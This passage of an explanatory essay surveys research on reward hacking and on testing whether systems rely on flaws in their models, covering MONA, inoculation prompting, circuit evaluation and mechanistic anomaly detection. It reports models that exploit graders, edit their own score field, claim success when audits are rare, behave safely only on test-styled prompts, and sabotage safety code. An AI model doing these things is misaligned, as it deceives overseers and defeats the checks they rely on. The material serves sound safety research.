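MONA depends on the overseer being able to judge a single step in advance. Where that holds, it should work against multi-step exploits that nobody has thought of, because it removes the reward for preparing them without having to recognise them. The evidence is an argument about incentives and tests in three environments, each built around a multi-step exploit that the researchers had in mind. MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing the expected answers into the program. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer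 wouldn't understand, such as AlphaGo's strange move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems and present it as preparation for more capable ones.

### What else a model learns from an exploit

An agent that copies a fix from a leftover file does little harm by itself, but the larger concern is that training on such behaviour changes what the model does elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they told a model about possible exploits and trained it on real coding environments vulnerable to them. As the model learned to use the exploits, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained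 when it worked as an agent.

The experiment began by giving the model knowledge of the exploits, so it shows what can happen once a model learns them, not how often a model would discover them unaided. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) adapts the design to smaller open models and uses two scorers. One has a loophole and supplies the reward, while the other is strict and only audits the results. If 90% of submitted programs pass the first scorer and 40% pass the second, at least half of all submitted programs passed through the loophole.

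IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study with four deliberately flawed environments. In one, the style of a request revealed whether it was a test, and models learned to refuse harmful requests only when they were written in the style of the tests. In another, models graded their own answers and learned to claim success when audits were rare. A third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and the fourth let models alter the field that held their score.

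The exploits carried over to new tasks and helped models find further exploits faster. When the researchers trained a second model on the output of one that cheated, the second model also cheated more. IBM's account gives no rates, so it doesn't show how large the transfer was. IBM Research attributes the exploits to flaws in the environment that arise even when the reward is correct. That description fits the first case better than the summaries, where the reward measured the wrong thing.

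### Asking for the exploit during training

If training on exploits teaches a model to disregard instructions in general, one remedy is to change the instructions so that the exploit no longer violates them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training example and left it out when they used the model. For instance, they trained a small model on programs that only returned the answer to one given test, and the prompts asked for code that worked on that test and failed on most other inputs.

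It probably works because training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the response probable. The model learns to write such programs when asked, and learns less about writing them unasked. In most cases tested, the requests that produced the most unwanted behaviour before training gave the best protection afterwards.

In one experiment, every program in the training data was an exploit, yet with two of the four requests tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It presumably still learned how to format code and follow the task. Unrelated instructions, such as one about the programming language C#, worked much less well, so the content of the request matters. The method also made models less likely to learn a false pattern in restaurant reviews, agree with users' wrong answers in arithmetic, or write insults in online arguments.

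The results can depend on how the instruction is worded. In the arithmetic experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, while "respond as if" worked far less well. The developer also has to know the unwanted behaviour well enough to ask for it. The model trained on one kind of arithmetic problem also agreed less with wrong answers on other tasks, but this doesn't show that the effect transfers to a different kind of exploit.

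Wichers and colleagues tested only training on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic experiment partly covers. When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that exploits were acceptable, it kept exploiting the coding environments, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The method therefore limits what else the model learns from exploiting but doesn't stop it from exploiting.

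Training a language model on programs with security holes can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Earlier work had found that telling the model during training to be a malicious, evil assistant reduced this misbehaviour in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 this way and found that it still misbehaved when the conversation began with any of several other instructions, including harmless ones. The training had tied much of the misbehaviour to certain contexts without removing it, so a developer who tested the model only with the usual prompt would have missed it.

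## Testing whether a finished system relies on what the abstraction leaves out

Any finished system may have a hidden dependence like that of the GPT-4.1 model, whether on a prompt, a temperature or a bug in a simulator, so somebody has to look for it. Wentworth expected people to become good at this because he saw abstractions as basically deterministic constraints. He thought that once people can detect that an abstraction has broken, handling it should be "straightforward (though not necessarily easy)", as he wrote in his reply to the question about V = IR in the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*.

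This works only if people know the constraint, measure the variables in it, tell harmful violations from harmless ones, and respond in time. Some systems meet all four conditions, but many interesting ones don't.

### When people can see a constraint break

Energy in a simulator is close to the ideal case. The program stores every position and speed, so it can work out the total energy at any step and compare it with what physics requires:

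energy now = energy at the start + work done by motors − losses to drag and friction

Suppose a simulated swimmer weighs 2 kilograms and starts from rest. Its motors supply 3 joules and drag removes 2, so it should have 1 joule of kinetic energy and be moving at 1 metre per second. If it is moving at 3 metres per second, it has 9 joules, and the simulator has created 8 of them. Checking the energy this way would have exposed Sims's twitching swimmers, whatever their scores.

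Voltages on a digital chip also have published limits, but an alarm that responded to any voltage in the forbidden middle range would sound whenever a gate switched. The useful constraint is that voltages must be outside that range at the clock edge, but Thompson's tone circuit has no clock. Checking only the output pin wouldn't help either, because the output is clean whatever the cells are doing inside.

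For most other systems, nobody has written the constraint down. A reviewer of *The Telephone Theorem* didn't know how to find such conserved quantities in general. To find them, Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would examine any environment and return the abstractions in it. In an early test on randomly connected networks of variables, two distant regions of 110 variables each shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. That supports the idea that short summaries exist, but people have no everyday concepts for random networks, so the test couldn't show whether the summaries match human ones.

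A reader of the same post tried another of Wentworth's suggestions on a simple particle simulation. The reader calculated how each particle's final position depends on all the starting positions, to see whether the strongest patterns correspond to whole objects. The method assumes that the system isn't chaotic, but the reader's numbers grew enormously even for an arrangement that looked stable, and Wentworth suspected chaos among the individual particles. If this is hard for a toy simulation, a constraint for "tree" is probably a long way off.

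Concepts such as justice may be harder still. One commenter argued that they depend on human social instincts and evolutionary history, so we may not be able to recover a concept just from what it refers to. Another gave the example of American law, which once gave landowners control of all the space above their land, but changed when aeroplanes made that unworkable. Wentworth replied that the legal definition had only ever been a proxy for the concept, and that people are bad at defining their own concepts. He may well be right, but this makes detection harder, because an engineer can only program a check on the definition, and a search can satisfy the definition while violating the concept.

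### Tests that need only a computer

The easiest test is to run the finished design again and record whether it stays within every validity condition on its card. Logging the resistor's power would have revealed the improvised heater's fault in one run, and logging the largest force would have done the same for Feldt's aircraft landings. The test cannot detect violations of conditions that nobody wrote down. An energy balance would also have missed box surfing in the hide-and-seek game, because the program counted the work done by the force that moved the boxes as legitimate.

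An engineer can test a finished design by keeping it fixed and recalculating its score with a smaller time step or a finer mesh, which requires only more computing. Suppose a simulated robot jumps 1.30 metres with steps of 10 milliseconds, 1.16 metres with 5, and 1.09 metres with 2.5. The first halving reduced the jump by 0.14 metres and the second by 0.07. If each further halving reduces it by half as much as the last, the remaining reductions add up to another 0.07 metres, so the simulator's equations predict a jump of about 1.02 metres. If the changes don't shrink, none of the figures is reliable. In a chaotic simulation, individual runs differ at every step length, so the engineer should compare averages over many runs.

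Rerunning the simulation with a smaller time step or a finer mesh reveals simulated creatures that gain energy from time-step errors and checkerboard designs that seem stiff only because of the grid. It can't reveal an error in the equations themselves. If the fan company's simulator treats blades as rigid, a 0.3-millimetre blade won't bend in the simulation, however fine the mesh is.

A second, independently written simulator can reveal programming mistakes, such as the bug that let ramps pass through walls, though two simulators built on the same physics library are hardly independent. When their results differ, the engineer can find where the runs first diverge and look at what was happening then. But the two can also give the same wrong result because both leave out bending, just as an ensemble of learned models can share an error.

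### Changing things that shouldn't matter

If the abstraction is correct, changing an omitted detail should not change the system's behaviour beyond the stated tolerance. The engineer can change the temperature, the chip, the random seed or the version of a software library, one at a time and then together. Such changes would expose the improvised timer and Foerster's linear network, which relied on how one setting rounded tiny numbers. The test should include conditions that training never used, since a system trained with randomisation may have learned to recognise those it was trained on.

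Measuring how close a system is to failing is more informative than recording only whether it fails. Thompson plotted his circuit's average output voltage for a range of input tones, and heating or cooling the chip moved the whole curve sideways. An engineer can tell from this shift that the circuit depends on temperature, even before it gives a wrong answer.

Testing a system under varied conditions won't reveal that it depends on something that stayed the same, such as the oscilloscope that Layzell's inverter needed. It can also miss a mechanism that the changes don't disturb. For example, the timer with a second, cool resistor works at every room temperature tested, but it still works by heat that the circuit diagram leaves out.

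Clamping can reveal such a mechanism. If the engineer bolts a large heat sink to the warm resistor, which shouldn't matter according to the diagram, the lamp stays dark. But clamping parts one at a time can miss small effects. Clamping certain cells in Thompson's circuit individually lowered the score too little for his program to detect, but clamping all of them together lowered it noticeably.

Some arithmetic shows why it helps to clamp parts in groups. Suppose the score varies randomly by 1% from trial to trial, and clamping one cell costs 0.1%. The difference between two averages of n trials each has a standard deviation of

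1% × √(2/n)

The engineer needs 800 trials with the clamp and 800 without for the loss to be twice this random variation. If ten such cells have effects that add up, the loss from clamping all ten is 1%, and eight trials with the clamps and eight without are enough. Clamping can still miss a mechanism that has a backup, because removing only one of two parts that do the same job changes nothing.

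The same test works on software. An engineer can delete comments, saved histories and leftover files, or save an image as a JPEG, and see whether the result gets worse. This would have exposed both the puzzle labels that a language model copied from comments and the photographs hidden in maps.

Testing in the real system is usually the most expensive step, and the only one that covers errors nobody has thought of. If a learned system has exploited the model's errors, its score falls in the real system, as it did for the Doom agents trained at low temperatures. The test doesn't reveal when a device relies on a mechanism the model omits, because the device still works. The engineer should also disconnect the measuring instruments for at least some of the trials and judge the result in another way, in case one of them is acting as part of the circuit.

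### How much 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a system goes through 300 varied trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A system that fails at least 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. An engineer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

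This limit applies only to conditions like those tried. If all 300 trials took place between 15 and 35 °C, they provide no statistical evidence about how the system behaves at freezing point. If the engineer divides them equally among six climates, each climate gets 50 trials and a limit of about 6%.

Trials that share a condition, such as the chip they run on, provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Even if one chip in ten can't run a circuit, 300 trials on a single good chip will all succeed. Testing 30 chips without finding a bad one shows only that the share of bad chips is probably below about 10%, however many times each chip was tested.

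A search can also exploit the test. A design that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the engineer tests 20 such designs and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The test is then part of the search, so any design it selects needs to be tested again on new trials that were not used to select it.

Similar arithmetic works when the engineer measures the size of an error instead of counting failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the number of samples needed to put a limit on the error in all but the worst few per cent of cases. With 59 random samples, the probability that the largest error is at least as big as the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of errors stay below, is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. Reaching the same probability for the 99th percentile takes 299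 samples.

None of these limits measures how bad the remaining cases are, and random trials are a poor way to find rare faults. Testers can therefore search for the conditions under which the system does worst.

### Testing a description of a neural network on its worst inputs

With a neural network, researchers often have to discover even the engineers' description of how it works. One kind of description is a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly does a particular task. Researchers have mostly judged circuits by how well they match the full network on average.

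uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the worst matches instead. They took three published circuits from small language models:

- The first completes sentences such as "Tom gave a ring to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier.
- The second completes a range of years with a later year.
- The third names the next undescribed parameter in the documentation of a computer program.

To run a circuit alone, they let its own connections carry signals from the sentence under test, while every other connection carried signals from a different sentence. This clamps everything that is irrelevant according to the description at once. They then measured the KL divergence between the full network's predictions and the circuit's. Each task had 1,000 test sentences and 1,000 replacements, giving a million pairs. Because the pairs aren't independent, they cautiously counted them as only 1,000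 samples when calculating statistical limits.

| Circuit | Average KL | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other person's name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Next parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

If the full network is nearly certain of an answer, a divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.6%. At 14.64, the probability is less than one in 2 million. Even the averages are high, probably in part because the replacement sentences differed from the tested ones in more ways than in the original studies. For names, the replacements could differ in the place and the object as well as the people.

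The name circuit did worst on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that other parts of the network become active only in romantic contexts. The data contained only eight objects, so there may be other undiscovered failures. In seven of the ten worst cases for the parameter circuit, the same replacement text made the circuit predict a parameter called "file" that wasn't in the tested program.

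Of the three simple descriptions, only the one for the year circuit survived this test. Even in the circuit's ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full network's. The largest mismatches came when the tested year was late in the century and the replacement year was early, which the researchers could explain by the different numbers of possible answers.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso connect their results to exploitation. If developers edited a reward model on the basis of such a circuit, a chatbot optimised against it might find inputs where the edit fails. They call this speculation, since nobody yet relies on circuits for safety in this way. It is a reasonable worry all the same, because a search would be looking for exactly the inputs that an average leaves out.

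### What it means for a description of a computation to hold

Erik Jenner, who co-wrote the critique of Wentworth's theory, proposed a general condition in *Research agenda* (2023). Let m be the complete state of a computation, and let s(m) be its state one step later. Let A(m) be the simplified state that the abstraction keeps, and g the rule for updating it. The abstraction is consistent if

A(s(m)) = g(A(m))

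On a digital chip, m includes every voltage, A reads the voltages as 0s and 1s, and g is the table of what each gate should do. The condition holds if letting the chip run and then reading the digits gives the same result as reading the digits first and looking up the next ones in the table.

With this equation, engineers can check whether a system stays within an abstraction, at least where they can measure m and already know A and g. They can calculate both sides for the states the system actually visits and flag any difference. A match proves little by itself, because an abstraction that keeps every detail satisfies the equation perfectly, and so does one that keeps none. Jenner therefore also asks for the smallest abstraction that still predicts the parts of the output people care about.

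He expects most real abstractions to leak, so the two sides of the equation will agree only approximately. The equation also matches each step of the computation with exactly one step of the abstraction, though one abstract step often covers many steps of the computation. The agenda contains no theorems or experiments, so it is best read as a definition for others to build on.

### Flagging a normal answer with an abnormal cause

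*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* explains that mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that an AI system produces for unusual reasons, without anyone having to understand those reasons.

Paul Christiano sets out the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In one example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. For a new plan, the model again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but because a thief will leave a fake. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so the detector has to examine how the model arrived at it.

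Here f(x) is the quantity of interest for input x, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. The method compares f(x) with its average over the trusted examples and estimates how much of the difference comes from the causes that normally make f vary. This differs from looking for strange inputs, as *MAD Agenda* also stresses, because a model can process a strange input in the normal way and an ordinary input in an abnormal way.

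One of Christiano's proposed tests uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, setting off one sensor and then a second exactly 200 steps later. Two separate gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings, but a detector given only examples of single gliders should still flag the pair.

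To do this in general, researchers need a precise definition of what explains a model's behaviour, a way to apply it to a single output, and a way to find explanations in large networks. Christiano thought finding explanations might be impossible. The Alignment Research Center still describes its work as theoretical research on producing such explanations.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many simpler statistical detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four names from the first set. They then had to recognise when the models used the faulty rule on hard questions with new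 names.

Many of the detectors record the network's internal activity and measure how far it lies from the trusted average, compared with the usual variation. With a single number x, this distance would be

|x − mean| / standard deviation

and with thousands of numbers, the formula also allows for the way they vary together.

Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best average was 0.936 for Mistral, but the same method reached only 0.791 for Llama. Both figures come from an easier setting where the detector could also use the unlabelled test questions. Arithmetic was generally easier than other subjects, and no detector worked for every model and task.

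In the most relevant cases, the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so checking the answers could not reveal it. The best detector for Mistral still scored 0.926 on these cases. This is good evidence that a network's internal activity can reveal when it reaches a correct answer by an unusual method, although the tasks were simple and the researchers had created the unusual method themselves.

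Earlier detectors of this kind relied partly on a shortcut. In the original data, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every abnormal one the name Bob, so a detector could do well by checking whether Alice was missing. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on most tasks, and in many cases much harder. A test for exploitation can rely on shortcuts too, so its designers also have to vary the irrelevant details in its data.

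Even a detector that scores 0.936 can raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If its scores for normal and abnormal answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of normal answers catches about 81% of abnormal ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is abnormal. Among 100,000 answers, the detector flags about 81 abnormal answers and 9,990 normal ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but are not yet good enough for high-stakes use.

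A detector may also correctly flag an anomaly that is harmless. How anomalies relate to bad behaviour is one of the core problems discussed in Filan (2023), an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. A comment on Christiano's post suggests that in the typical important case, people will want a system to act for unusual reasons. AlphaGo's famous move would probably have set off a detector trained on ordinary games.

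When an alarm correctly flags harmful behaviour, Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. He adds that this may be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the right behaviour in that case. Wentworth's confidence about handling violations seems least justified in these situations.

### A checklist

These tests show whether a physical design passes, works by another mechanism, or fails outside the model. The same order of testing works for a software agent if "real system" means tasks whose answers the agent can't find or guess from a test.

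1. Before testing, write down the score that the model predicts, the acceptable difference and the validity conditions.
2. Run the design in the model again and log every condition. If it breaks one, treat the score as unproven.
3. Recalculate the score with a finer step or mesh, then in a second simulator. If it drops by more than the acceptable difference, the design very probably fails outside the model. Repair the model or restrict the search before building anything.
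4. Build the design and run it in the real system, with and without the instruments attached. If it falls well short of the predicted score, it fails outside the model.
5. If it works, ask whether the engineers' own description predicts that it should. If not, it works by another mechanism.
6. Clamp the parts that should be idle, hold the omitted details constant, and then vary them. If performance changes by more than the description allows, it works by another mechanism. Find that mechanism and add it to the description, or limit the design to the conditions in which it has worked.
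7. If nothing has changed, run fresh trials across the conditions of use and calculate the limit on the failure rate. If that limit is low enough for the purpose, the design passes for those conditions.
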